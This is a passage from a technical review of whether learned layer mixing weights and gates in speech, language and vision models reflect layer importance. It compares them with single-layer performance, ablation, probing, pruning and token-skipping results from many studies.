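The correlation is strong enough to make the weights a reasonable guide only for speech enhancement. For phonemes, speakers and emotions, the weights contain some information about how the layers rank, but not enough to choose a layer with confidence. On speaker identification, the layer with the highest weight was not the best layer in either model. The weights also jumped between neighbouring layers while performance changed smoothly. All five correlations had p-values below 0.05, but these are probably too small because neighbouring layers have similar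 vectors and so aren't independent observations.

For voice conversion, the weights favoured the worse layers. The system must keep the words, discard the original voice, and work for speakers it did not hear in training. Yang and colleagues explain that layers rich in speaker information let the original voice leak through and misdirect training. Information that helps on the training recordings can then worsen results for a new speaker, a danger de Vries and colleagues had warned about. In HuBERT Large, the best single layer had a distortion of 7.06, against 7.22 for the weighted average (lower is better).

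The correlations above already account for one large source of error, which is that layers differ in scale. In early experiments by Yang and colleagues, the last layers of the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM had very small values and received extremely large weights. Yet the single-layer tests showed that wav2vec 2.0's last layer held little useful information. Yang and colleagues infer that the weights both even out differences in scale and select the informative layers. To isolate the selection, they normalised each layer's vectors before averaging them, and they calculated the correlations from these normalised runs.

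Gates have the same problem with scale. A vector of size 10 with a weight of 0.01 contributes about as much to the average as a vector of size 0.1 with a weight of 0.99, so a useful layer with small outputs can need a large weight. A useless layer with small outputs may get a large weight for a different reason. SUPERB's average has no scale factor $\gamma$ and its weights must add up to 1, so moving weight to that layer shrinks the contribution of all the others while adding almost nothing.

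Multiplying each weight by the size of what it scales can help, but the correction has to include every factor that affects that size. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) studied speaker-recognition networks whose blocks produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so they passed each vector through a learned matrix before averaging. They then multiplied each weight by the size of its matrix. This corrects for differences in the size of the matrices but not of the vectors, so a block that produces large vectors would still need less weight than one that produces small vectors to contribute the same amount.

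Even with scale removed, we shouldn't expect the weights to correlate perfectly with single-layer performance. Suppose layers 12 and 13 have identical vectors. Only the sum of their weights affects the average, so 0.2 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.4 and 0. The two layers would perform equally well alone, whatever their weights. A layer's weight depends on the other layers in the average, so a good layer can get a low weight because another layer supplies the same information. Some of the mismatch in the SUPERB study may therefore come from redundancy rather than a failure of training, but the weights still don't measure how much information each layer holds.

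### Newer tests find a somewhat better match, but unstable weights

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports a higher mean rank correlation between mixing weights and single-layer performance, 0.66 across ten combinations of task and speech model. The weights are therefore a better guide here than in most of the SUPERB tasks. But a measure of how closely each layer's vectors match the identity of the spoken words reached 0.90, even though it was the same for every task, while the weights were learned separately for each one. In most of the tasks, the best single layer did at least as well as the weighted average.

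*Shared Doubt* (2026) examines classifiers that estimate how confident one should be in a language model's answer, and compares their layer weights across training languages and random seeds. Classifiers trained on different languages ranked the layers fairly similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.69, but the weights varied more between random seeds than between languages. A classifier with equal fixed weights performed about as well as one with learned weights. If performance hardly depends on the weights, training would not push them strongly toward particular values, which would help explain why they vary between seeds.

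The researchers also ablated windows of three neighbouring layers, which sometimes improved performance. They conclude that the ablation pattern is a property of the vectors themselves and doesn't depend on the learned weights. Ablation gives better evidence than the weights about which depths help the classifier.

The learned weights also depend on the classifier's design. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that softmax weights tend to spread over many layers when a small neural network takes the weighted average as input. The paper addresses this with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give some layers a weight of exactly 0. Large weights on only a few layers may therefore reflect the choice of sparsemax as well as differences between the layers.

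Learned weights also depend on what other input the system receives. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) compares learned weights with the amount of phonetic information in each layer. That information peaked in the upper layers, but a system trained to reconstruct clean sound gave most weight to layer 0, which has more acoustic detail. When the system also received a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, the weights shifted slightly towards the middle layers, even though the speech model was the same. The spectrogram may have supplied some of the acoustic detail that the system had been getting from layer 0.

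Researchers still use the weights to infer which layers hold the information. *HydraQE* (2026), a system for judging speech translations, gave most weight to layers 16 to 24 of its underlying model and almost none to the lowest and highest layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that the system relies on the model's representation of meaning. This is plausible and agrees with earlier studies of where meaning is easiest to read. But differences in vector size or overlap between neighbouring layers could produce a similar pattern, so the weights alone can't establish that interpretation.

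### Information can be available without being used

Even if we solved all these problems and each weight perfectly measured how much information about the task a classifier could extract at that depth, the weights would not show whether the model uses that information. For example, two models could have the same first 12 layers, with later layers that rely on the nesting depth of brackets in one model and ignore it in the other. A classifier that reads layers 0 to 12 receives the same vectors from both models, so the same training gives it the same weights, even though only one model uses nesting depth.

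*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why an accurate probe may not show what drives a model. Later layers may never use the property, or the probe may have detected a correlated one, such as word frequency rather than part of speech. Both objections apply to a weighted average of layer outputs because it is also the input to a probe.

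Experiments have found gaps in both directions between what a probe can read from a layer and what affects the model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image transformers that count objects. The researchers replaced vectors from one image with those from another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layer, a probe could read the count well from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction even though a probe could recover little about the count. A method that ranks layers by how well a probe can read them would favour the final layer, even though these vectors no longer influenced the prediction there.

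Information can also be equally readable at every layer while the layers differ in their causal effects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. Changing the vectors along a single direction at layer 5 had a clear effect of 33.2 percentage points. In another model, BAGEL, probe accuracy was at least 0.999 at every layer, but a similar change in layers 21 to 26 had no effect distinguishable from chance. The researchers warn that equal probe accuracy doesn't make layers causally equivalent. Near-perfect accuracy at every depth would also leave little basis for mixing weights to favor one layer over another.

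The features a probe relies on can overlap with those that affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into many separate features and ranks them by how strongly a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many features that the probe relied on seemed to have little influence on the model's behaviour, but a smaller set consistently affected both the probe and the model. Finding that set required measuring effects on the model's output, because the probe's weights don't show them.

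For some purposes, it only matters whether the information is available in a layer. Someone who wants only a classifier can keep the layers up to the deepest one it uses and discard the rest, since later layers don't affect earlier vectors. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) selects a single layer from the geometry of its vectors, without labels. In 84 of 383 groups of tests on encoder models, the selected layer was in the lowest fifth of the network, and classifiers using it did 2.30 percentage points better on average than those using the final layer. Those classifiers didn't need the upper 80% of the layers, though the original model would still need them to produce its own output.

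## Can layers with low gates be removed or left untrained?

Gates can be useful even if they don't measure each layer's importance correctly. Someone who wants a smaller model only needs to find layers that the model can do without, and someone with a limited training budget only needs to find layers that can stay untrained during fine-tuning. Several groups have trained gates to find such layers, with good results in some cases. But the training loss, the data and any fine-tuning afterwards also affect those results, so we can't credit all of the success to the gates.

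### Removing layers permanently

In *TinyFusion*, Fang and colleagues halved the depth of DiT-XL, a 28-layer image generator. They trained the gates alongside a LoRA update to favour sets of layers that recover well when fine-tuned. They then fine-tuned the selected 14-layer model, and models pruned in other ways, for 100,000 steps each. The table gives each model's loss straight after pruning and its Fréchet inception distance (FID) after fine-tuning. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

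| How the researchers chose the 14 layers | Loss before fine-tuning | FID after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained gates | 0.98 | 5.73 |
| At random, taking the model with the median loss | 0.99 | 6.45 |
| First and last layers, with the rest evenly spaced | 1.28 | 7.43 |
| At random, taking the model with the lowest loss | 0.20 | 20.69 |
| By the effect of removing each layer | 0.21 | 21.15 |
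| By the similarity of each layer's input and output | 0.20 | 22.28 |

The ablation effect predicted recovery poorly here, and the trained gates did far better. However, the random model with the median loss reached 6.45, close to the gates' result. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned only one such model, so it may have recovered unusually well by chance. If it was typical, many sets of 14 layers would recover nearly as well, and the main benefit of the gates would be avoiding the sets that recover badly.

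Training the gates for recovery, by including a LoRA update, improved FID in shorter runs with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. When the gates had to keep one layer in every pair, FID was 33.39 with the update and 39.56 with the weights frozen. When they had to keep two in every four, it was 34.21 with the update and 37.82 without.

When the gates had to keep seven layers in each half of the network, FID was much worse, at 49.41 even with the update. Any set with one layer from every pair also has seven layers in each half, so this looser rule allowed all 16,384 sets that the pairs rule did, out of about 11.8 million in total. A better set was therefore available, but gate training did not select it. Training minimised the loss and not FID, which may explain part of the gap, but Fang and colleagues also say that small blocks are much easier to optimise. A low gate can therefore mean either that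 the model can spare the layer or that the search failed.

After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the 14-layer model reached an FID of 3.92, or 2.86 when it was also trained to imitate the original model. The original scored 2.27 and ran at about half the speed. For comparison, a 24-layer model trained from scratch for a million steps scored 3.73. Pruning with gates produced a good small model with relatively little training, but much of the final quality came from imitating the original.

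Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, remove a block of neighbouring layers from a language model. They fix the length of the block, $n$, and train a single number, its starting position $a$. The gate on layer $i$ is

$$m_i = 1 - \sigma\big(k(i-a)\big)\,\sigma\big(k(a+n-1-i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$, usually 5, controls how sharp the edges of the block are. The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the gated one, on 3,000 short samples of web text. After training, the researchers round $a$ to a whole number, remove the block, and fine-tune only the two layers on either side of the cut.

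The gated model used in training doesn't quite match the final model. Suppose $n = 6$ and $a = 10$, so the block covers layers 10 to 15. The formula gives gates below 0.01 for layers 11 to 14, but 0.5 for layers 10 and 15, because one of the two sigmoids is at its midpoint there. Raising $k$ doesn't change the 0.5 gates. Layers 10 and 15 are therefore only partly removed during training, while the final model drops all six layers.

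When Lu and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA2-7B, the model kept about 91.0% of its average score on standard tests, 2.15% more than with the best competing method. When they removed 30%, it kept 83.3%, and the lead shrank to 0.3%. The lead was larger for bigger models. With 20% removed, LLaMA3-70B kept 95.34%, at least 4.29% more than with the other methods.

It is hard to say how much of this lead comes from the gates. Many competing methods fine-tune with LoRA instead of tuning the layers next to the cut. Different studies also used different evaluation software, which is why Lu and colleagues compare the share of performance retained. They cite an earlier comparison in which removing the last several layers worked better than many complex scores, so removing the last layers is an important baseline.

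Gates are also mostly unnecessary once the block length is fixed. A block of six layers can start at only 27 positions in a 32-layer model. Trying them all on 100 texts would take 2,700 forward passes and would find the best position for those texts. Gradient descent on $a$ could stop at a worse position, depending on where it started.

These gates can't rank layers by importance, because only one number is trainable. A layer whose removal alone would do a lot of harm can get a gate of almost 0 because removing its neighbours would do little. Two layers in the middle of the block have nearly the same gate regardless of what they do.

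TLC, a method presented at AAAI 2025, instead scores layers by their batch normalisation parameters. These include a learned scale for each channel, which multiplies values already normalised to a standard size. This makes the scale easier to compare between layers than a gate whose size can be offset by the weights before it. But LLaMA-style models don't use batch normalisation, so the score can't be applied to them directly.

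### Skipping a layer for some tokens

A layer may be useful for some tokens and unnecessary for others, in which case removing it entirely would be wasteful. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, describe GateSkip, which puts an input-dependent gate on every attention and MLP branch:

$$h' = h + o \odot \sigma(W_G h + b)$$

Here $o$ is the branch's output, $W_G$ and $b$ are trainable, and each coordinate of the output has its own gate. The researchers start $b$ at 5, which makes every gate about 0.99, so the model at first behaves almost as it did without gates. They then train the gates and all the model's weights together on the usual prediction loss plus a penalty that pushes the gates towards 0. During training, they gradually lower the share of tokens that each layer processes from 100% to 80%, so that the model adapts to skipping.

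When the model is in use, GateSkip averages each token's gates to get one score per branch. To save 15% of the computation, it skips the lowest-scoring 15% of tokens at each layer and passes their vectors on unchanged. It therefore uses the gates to compare tokens within a layer, not to compare layers. Suppose two tokens score 0.9 and 0.8 in one layer and 0.2 and 0.1 in another. If each layer can process half of the tokens, both layers skip one token, even though the second layer's scores are much lower.

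Laitenberger and colleagues report savings of up to 15% on long-form reasoning while keeping over 90% of baseline accuracy. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B show that the choice of baseline matters. These are average scores on two tests in which the model writes out its reasoning:

| Model | Computation saved | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 0% | 30.97 |
| GateSkip | 0% | 23.53 |
| GateSkip | 15% | 22.14 |
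| Random skipping | 15% | 1.67 |

With 15% skipped, the gated model kept 94% of its accuracy at full computation, but only 71% of the ungated model's accuracy. Most of the loss came from adding and training the gates, before any skipping. Random skipping did far worse, which suggests that the gate scores contain useful information about tokens. A stricter test would skip random tokens in the GateSkip model, because training had prepared that model for skipping.

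With GateSkip, the accuracy of an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters rose from 36.5% to 49.0% on the reasoning tests, and stayed at 49.0% with 20% of the computation saved. But on tests that score the likelihood of fixed answers, its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 36.7% before any skipping. Because the gates and weights train together, gains and losses at full computation could come from the new weights rather than the gates.

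*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) compared a gated model with an ordinary model that had fewer layers. The gated model was a 12-layer language model, trained from scratch, in which each token could skip a block of middle layers. Each layer in the first half computes a non-negative number from the token's vector. The layer's gate is 1 minus the running total of these numbers, or 0 once the total reaches 1. The second half uses the same gates in reverse order.

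For example, if the first three layers produce 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their gates are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The gates on layers 10 to 12 are then 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the token skips everything from layer 3 to layer 10. Since the running total can only grow, no gate can be higher than one nearer the ends of the network. Low gates in the middle are built into the design, so they aren't evidence that the middle layers are less important.

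Without any control on sparsity, the gates stayed open and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one. Lawson and Aitchison therefore added a self-adjusting penalty to keep the average and spread of each layer's gates near chosen targets. They compared the gated models with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers, all trained on about 10 billion tokens. Even when they assumed that skipping a layer saved all of its computation, the gated models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers that used the same amount of computation.

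This is a negative result for one design at a small scale. It doesn't rule out gains from pruning a large pretrained model, where training a smaller model from scratch may take far more compute than pruning. But it shows why a gated model should have to beat a shallower one, and not just random skipping, because a model can tolerate the loss of its low-gate layers and still be a poor use of the same computation.

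### Leaving layers untrained

Gates can also scale the changes that fine-tuning makes to a layer. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, used such gates to find out which parts of a model need to change when it learns to follow instructions. By "layer" they mean a single weight matrix, of which the models they studied have 225, and not a whole transformer layer. They first fine-tune the model until the loss is stable, then freeze everything and train one score $s_i$ for each matrix:

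$$W_i = W_i^{0} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta W_i$$

where $W_i^0$ is the pretrained matrix and $\Delta W_i$ is the change from fine-tuning. A gate of 0 restores the pretrained matrix and leaves the layer running. The gate therefore tests whether the model needs the change, not whether it needs the layer. A matrix that is vital to the model but was already suitable for the new task should get a low score.

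The paper defines importance with a limit on how many gates can be open, but the loss that Shi and colleagues minimise has neither that limit nor a sparsity penalty. By Derivation 2, a gate that starts at exactly 1 would therefore stay there if the changes have converged. Shi and colleagues tested starting scores of 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to gates of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73. From these values, the loss would generally push the gates back up, so the scores would mostly reflect how fast each gate rises in the 128 batches of training. The scores could still rank the changes sensibly, because the loss pushes harder on the gates of changes that matter more.

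To check whether the scores are stable, the researchers took the 75% of matrices with the highest scores in each run and measured the overlap between runs with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The last row gives the overlap expected between two random sets of this size.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Three instruction datasets, LLaMA 2-7B | 0.90–0.91 |
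| Three instruction datasets, Mistral-7B | 0.89–0.93 |
| Three random seeds, LLaMA 2-7B | 0.91–0.92 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| LLaMA 2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.70 |
| Random sets | 0.60 |

An overlap of 0.90 is well above chance, even though sets this large must overlap a lot. Two runs agree on about 47 of the 56 matrices that each leaves out, where random choice would give about 14. Changing the dataset made hardly more difference than changing the random seed. But the overlap between the two models is not far above chance, so a ranking from one model is a weak guide to the ranking in another.

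Shi and colleagues conclude that a model learns similar capabilities from different alignment datasets. The overlap fits that explanation, but anything else that stays the same between datasets, such as a matrix's size or position in the network, could make the scores agree. In another model, they found an overlap of nearly 0.86 between two mathematical reasoning datasets. Comparing the scores for instruction-following with those for a very different task in the same model would help separate these explanations.

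They also tested the scores by freezing the lowest-scoring quarter of the matrices and fine-tuning the rest. With LoRA on LLaMA 2-7B, accuracy on MMLU was 45.78% with this learned selection frozen, 44.58% with no freezing, and 44.23% and 43.98% with two random selections frozen. On MT-Bench, which uses another model to grade conversations, the scores were 4.15 with the learned selection, 3.98 with no freezing, and 3.96 and 3.89 with the random selections. These differences may not be reliable, because the paper elsewhere reports 4.33 for what appears to be the same learned selection. On a third test, one of the random selections did slightly better than the learned one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the lowest-scoring quarter can stay frozen without harm, but weaker evidence that freezing it improves the model.

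Training only the top-scoring matrices is a harder test. In Mistral-7B, the MT-Bench score was 4.39 with the top 10%, 4.53 with the top 20% and 4.75 with the top 30%, compared with 4.68 when every matrix was trainable. So training the other 70% was not necessary for this result, even though many of those matrices count as "important" if we choose to train the top 75%.

Other studies of where alignment happens locate it in different parts of the network. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports large gains from tuning only the bottom layers of Llama 3.1-8B and limited gains from tuning only the top ones. This fits a result from Shi and colleagues, whose model's MT-Bench score fell to 3.71 when they froze the first layers but not when they froze the last. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Zhao, Gong and colleagues, reports that the final layers were the most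 sensitive, yet updating only the middle layers beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2%.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) also favours the middle layers, but on different evidence. In one pair of models, the researchers copied activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model, one layer at a time. Copying had the largest effect in a narrow band of middle layers. But activations in the middle of a network already include the effects of changes to earlier layers, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning had to change the middle layers themselves. Methods that measure where training helps can therefore identify different layers from methods that measure where its effects are visible, and both can be right.

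### A set of spare layers is not a ranking

All these methods select layers as a set, for a particular budget, dataset and recovery procedure. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter by comparing seven ways of searching for 7 or 9 layers to remove from three models with about 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning afterwards. None of the seven trains gates, but training gates is another way to search for such a set.

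Each search ran twice, once to keep perplexity low on web text and once to minimise a loss based on answers to common-sense questions. The perplexity-based searches mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while the question-based searches removed layers that were more spread out. Layers that are nearly useless for answering these questions can be essential for predicting ordinary text. The simplest search removes the layers that do the least damage when each is removed alone. When it removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B, average perplexity was 32.42 with the perplexity-based search and 54,071 with the question-based one. But accuracy on six reasoning tests was almost the same, at 54.72% and 53.30%, compared with 74.09% for the full model.

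Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of data and objective affects which layers a method removes, and the resulting perplexity, far more than the search does. But changing the search shifted accuracy by up to 7.51 percentage points, while changing the data and objective shifted it by at most 5.76. The study changed the data and objective together, so we can't tell which of them mattered more, and it used one random seed. Even so, if trained gates and ablation disagree about a layer, we should first check that both used the same data and loss.

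Different sets of layers can also be almost equally good to remove. When the seven searches each removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B to keep perplexity low, they removed 19 different layers in total, and no layer was in all seven sets. Yet six of the searches, which together removed at least 12 different layers, ended with average perplexities between 22.90 and 25.86. A layer's removal is therefore weak evidence that it matters less than the layers that stayed, because another search might have kept it and reached almost the same perplexity.

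Some scores try to account for these interactions while still giving each layer its own number. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A layer's Shapley value is its average effect on performance over all the orders in which one could remove the layers. This uses more information than single ablation, but it can't turn the best sets into a ranking if the sets themselves don't follow one. Consider a model with three layers:

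| Layers removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| A | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.0 |
| A and C | 1.0 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1.4 |

The best single layer to remove is A, but the best pair to remove is B and C. The Shapley values are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for each of the others, so ranking by them gives the right pair but the wrong single layer. Ranking by single ablation gives the right single layer, but removing the pair it picks does twice as much damage as removing B and C. Gates trained separately for each number of removals could find the best set each time, closing A in the first case and B and C in the second. If we read those gates as importance scores, they would rank A below B and C in the first case and above them in the second.

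## Do gate values agree with ablation when both are measured?

Very few published studies have measured learned gates and ablation effects in the same model, and none appears to have done so for a frozen language model with one scalar gate per layer. The closest comparisons use learned weights on the connections between layers, gates on an extra signal, or gates on input features. In these studies, the component with the largest gate is often not the one whose removal hurts performance most.

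### Routing weights in a small language model

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studies a 28-layer language model with 0.6 billion parameters and an unusual residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, each branch reads the residual stream, in which every earlier output has a coefficient of 1. In this model, each branch reads a weighted average of several earlier vectors, called sources. The weights come from a softmax and are recomputed for each token. To save memory, the model groups its layers into blocks and keeps one summary vector for each completed block.

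Javadov sorted the sources into four groups: the token embedding, the current state (the block still in progress), the most recent completed block, and all older completed blocks. To ablate a group, he set its routing weights to 0 and rescaled the others so that they again added up to 1:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\,\alpha_{s'}}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the original weight of source $s$, and $m_s$ is 0 for the ablated group and 1 for the rest. In the MLP branches, the average weights are 0.228 for the embedding, 0.603 for the current state, 0.085 for the most recent block and 0.083 for the older blocks. With these weights, removing the embedding raises the current state's weight to about 0.78 and the other two to about 0.11 each. Unlike zero ablation, this also strengthens the remaining sources.

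The test used 200 prompts, each with a short list of names paired with values. The model had to pick one name's value from four options. The table compares each group's average weight with the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when that group is removed.

| Source | Weight in attention branches | Cost of removal there | Weight in MLP branches | Cost of removal there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
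| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In the MLP branches, the current state had more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding hurt performance five times as much as removing the current state. In the attention branches, too, the source with the largest weight was not the one whose removal hurt performance most. The most recent completed block had a weight of nearly 0.1 in both kinds of branch, yet removing it made almost no difference. Javadov describes this as a sharp dissociation between weight and causal importance and recommends treating average weights as hypotheses to test by intervention.

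The rankings agree better than that description suggests. In each kind of branch, the two sources with the largest weights were also the two whose removal did the most harm, but in the opposite order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Two random rankings of four items agree at least that well one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a real relationship. The weights were clearly a poor guide to how much each source mattered.

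Some of the mismatch may come from how the two quantities were measured. The weights are averages over all 28 layers, taken at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. The ablations covered all 200 prompts and are not described as limited to the last token. Almost the entire effect of removing the embedding came from the MLP branches in the first third of the network, but the average weight also includes many branches where removing it changed nothing. It would be fairer to compare weights and ablation effects at the same depths and tokens.

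As with mixing weights, removing a source with a substantial weight can leave performance unchanged if another source is nearly identical to it. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) argue that models of this kind have such redundancy. In a 28-layer model, the largest routing weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers, which they attribute to sources too similar to tell apart. Their argument is strongest when each source is a running total of everything before it. In the block version, the total restarts at each boundary, so the summaries need not overlap as much. Javadov does not report how similar his sources were, but he warns that other pathways may have substituted for the one he removed.

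Luo and colleagues instead route over the change that each branch or block makes to the stream, and the largest weights stay at about 0.6. A weight on a branch's own output is much closer to a layer gate than a weight on a running total is. Their models would therefore be well suited to comparing weights with ablation, but Luo and colleagues do not report removing sources one at a time.

### A control with nothing learned in its weights

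Javadov ran the same ablations on an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data with standard residual connections. He loaded it into the routing code with a fixed formula for the weights. With $S$ sources available, the current state gets

$$\frac{e^3}{S - 1 + e^3}$$

and the other sources share the rest equally. This is 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight, and it averages 0.840 over the depth of the model. The measured average was also 0.840, in both attention and MLP branches. These weights do not depend on the input and contain nothing learned in training.

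Removing the current state from all branches of the control model raised the loss by 8.24, while removing any other group raised it by at most 0.02. Removing the embedding from all branches raised the loss by 7.25 in the model trained with routing, compared with 0.001 in the control. This kind of ablation therefore does not produce a large embedding effect in every model.

The control also shows that weights can match ablation results without any learning about importance. Its weights rank the four groups in the same order as the ablation effects, although the three smallest effects are too close to zero to rank reliably. The largest weight matches the largest effect because the ordinary model learned to read the latest state unmixed, and the formula happens to put most of the weight on that state. One such match is therefore not enough to show that training set the weights according to which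 source matters.

These results come from one trained model, one control and one artificial task. The models were right 54% and 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much the weights or the ablation effects would change with another random seed.

### Small gates with large effects

Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *SATFormer*, compared gates with ablation layer by layer. Attention combines "value" vectors, one for each token. SATFormer lets every later layer $n$ add some of the first layer's value vectors to its own:

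$$V'^{(n)} = V^{(n)} + \alpha^{(n)} V^{(1)}$$

The gate $\alpha^{(n)}$ depends on the token and the attention head. It can be exactly 0 and has no upper limit. It controls an extra input to the attention branch, not the branch's output.

The researchers set a layer's gates to 0, which cut off its access to the first layer's values. They also replaced the gates with their mean, which is not the same as mean ablation. This kept the average amount of access but removed the differences between tokens and heads. Both changes increased perplexity, so the model used the first layer's values and benefited from varying its access to them across tokens and heads.

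The average gates were largest in the later layers, but disturbing some earlier layers, where the gates were small, greatly raised perplexity. Gunasekaran and colleagues conclude that gate size alone does not fully measure functional importance. They suggest that later layers amplify or reuse small contributions from earlier layers.

Averaging could also explain part of the mismatch, because a gate can be large on a few tokens and still have a low average. The effect of a gate depends, too, on the size of the layer's own value vectors. If those vectors are small in an early layer, adding even a little of the first layer's values could change the result considerably.

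The gates matched another measurement better than they matched ablation. The researchers read off a prediction from the residual stream at each depth and compared SATFormer with an ordinary transformer. SATFormer's predictions were worse at first but became better than the ordinary transformer's in the later layers, where the gates were larger. So the gates roughly followed the depth at which better predictions became readable, while ablation also showed that earlier layers were important. The researchers caution that this overlap doesn't show that the gates caused the improvement.

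They plot the effect of each layer but don't report a correlation, and they trained each model only once. The results show that a small gate can have a large effect, but not how well gates and ablation agree overall.

Farazi and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between gate size and effect on accuracy across different designs of their vision-language model. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.005 reduced accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. In the designs that scaled the added signal to the size of the text embeddings, the final gates reached 0.36 in absolute value, but at those values the signal changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. A gate about 70 times larger had a much smaller effect because it multiplied a different signal.

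In another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, all 15 training runs ended with gates of at most 0.018, and ablation also showed that the signal made little difference. But when the researchers forced one of these gates almost fully open, to about 0.9, accuracy changed by only 0.17 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The model's answers hardly depended on the signal at either setting, so the small trained gate does not explain why the signal was unimportant.

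### Memory gates that nobody has ablated

Some gates are much closer in form to layer gates, but researchers have interpreted them without the matching ablation. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a language model that processes one sentence at a time, compresses each sentence into a vector, and keeps the 40 most recent vectors in a memory. Six of the model's 12 layers read from this memory, and each of them multiplies what it adds to the residual stream by a single learned number.

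In three training runs, these gates grew over time and became larger in the deeper layers. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland call the gate a "direct readout" of how much weight the model gives the memory at each depth. They suggest that the deeper layers rely more on memory, while the earlier ones mostly process the current sentence.

As support, they cite a run in which errors on later sentences could not train the vectors of earlier ones, and perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0. This is good evidence that how the model learns its sentence vectors matters. But every memory layer still had access to the memory in that run, so the result doesn't show that deeper layers depend on it more. The gates also trained together with the weights in a pre-norm network, so the rescaling symmetry and the growth of the residual stream could both have affected gate sizes.

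The direct test would be to set the six gates to 0 one at a time in the trained model and measure perplexity, which takes seven evaluations including the unchanged model. If Borazjanizadeh and McClelland are right, closing a deeper gate should raise perplexity more than closing a shallower one. But closing a gate removes everything the branch adds, including any part that barely depends on what the memory contains. To test reliance on the remembered content, one could leave the gates unchanged and give one layer at a time the sentence vectors of an unrelated document.

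Neither test would completely cut the model off from earlier text, because the model also starts each sentence with the previous sentence's vector. With only six layers, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to differ clearly from chance, so the test would need several trained models.

Laitenberger and colleagues also describe the average gate values in their token-skipping model as the importance of each layer. In the attention branches, the values were highest in the first layer (layer 0) and lowest in layer 13. The values in the MLP branches were uniformly high, which they take as a sign that nearly every token needs them all. But these gates started at about 0.99, so a high final value could also mean that training barely moved them. The comparison they report is with skipping random tokens, which tests whether the gates choose the right tokens, not whether they rank the layers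 correctly.

### Feature gates that rank importance almost backwards

The clearest disagreement comes from outside language models. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to infer four properties of a simulated group of neurons from its electrical signal. The networks received seven summary features of the signal, such as total power and dominant frequency, at each of five electrodes. A small additional network computed a gate for each feature from the sample, and the model multiplied the feature by its gate before inference. One version used independent sigmoid gates and the other a softmax over the seven features. The gates were trained with the rest of the network, without a sparsity penalty.

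For comparison, the researchers removed each feature in turn, retrained the network from scratch, and measured the fall in $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the network's estimates explain. They repeated everything with nine random seeds. The gate score is the average of the gate times the absolute value of the feature, after standardising each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

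| Feature | Fall in $R^2$ after retraining without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

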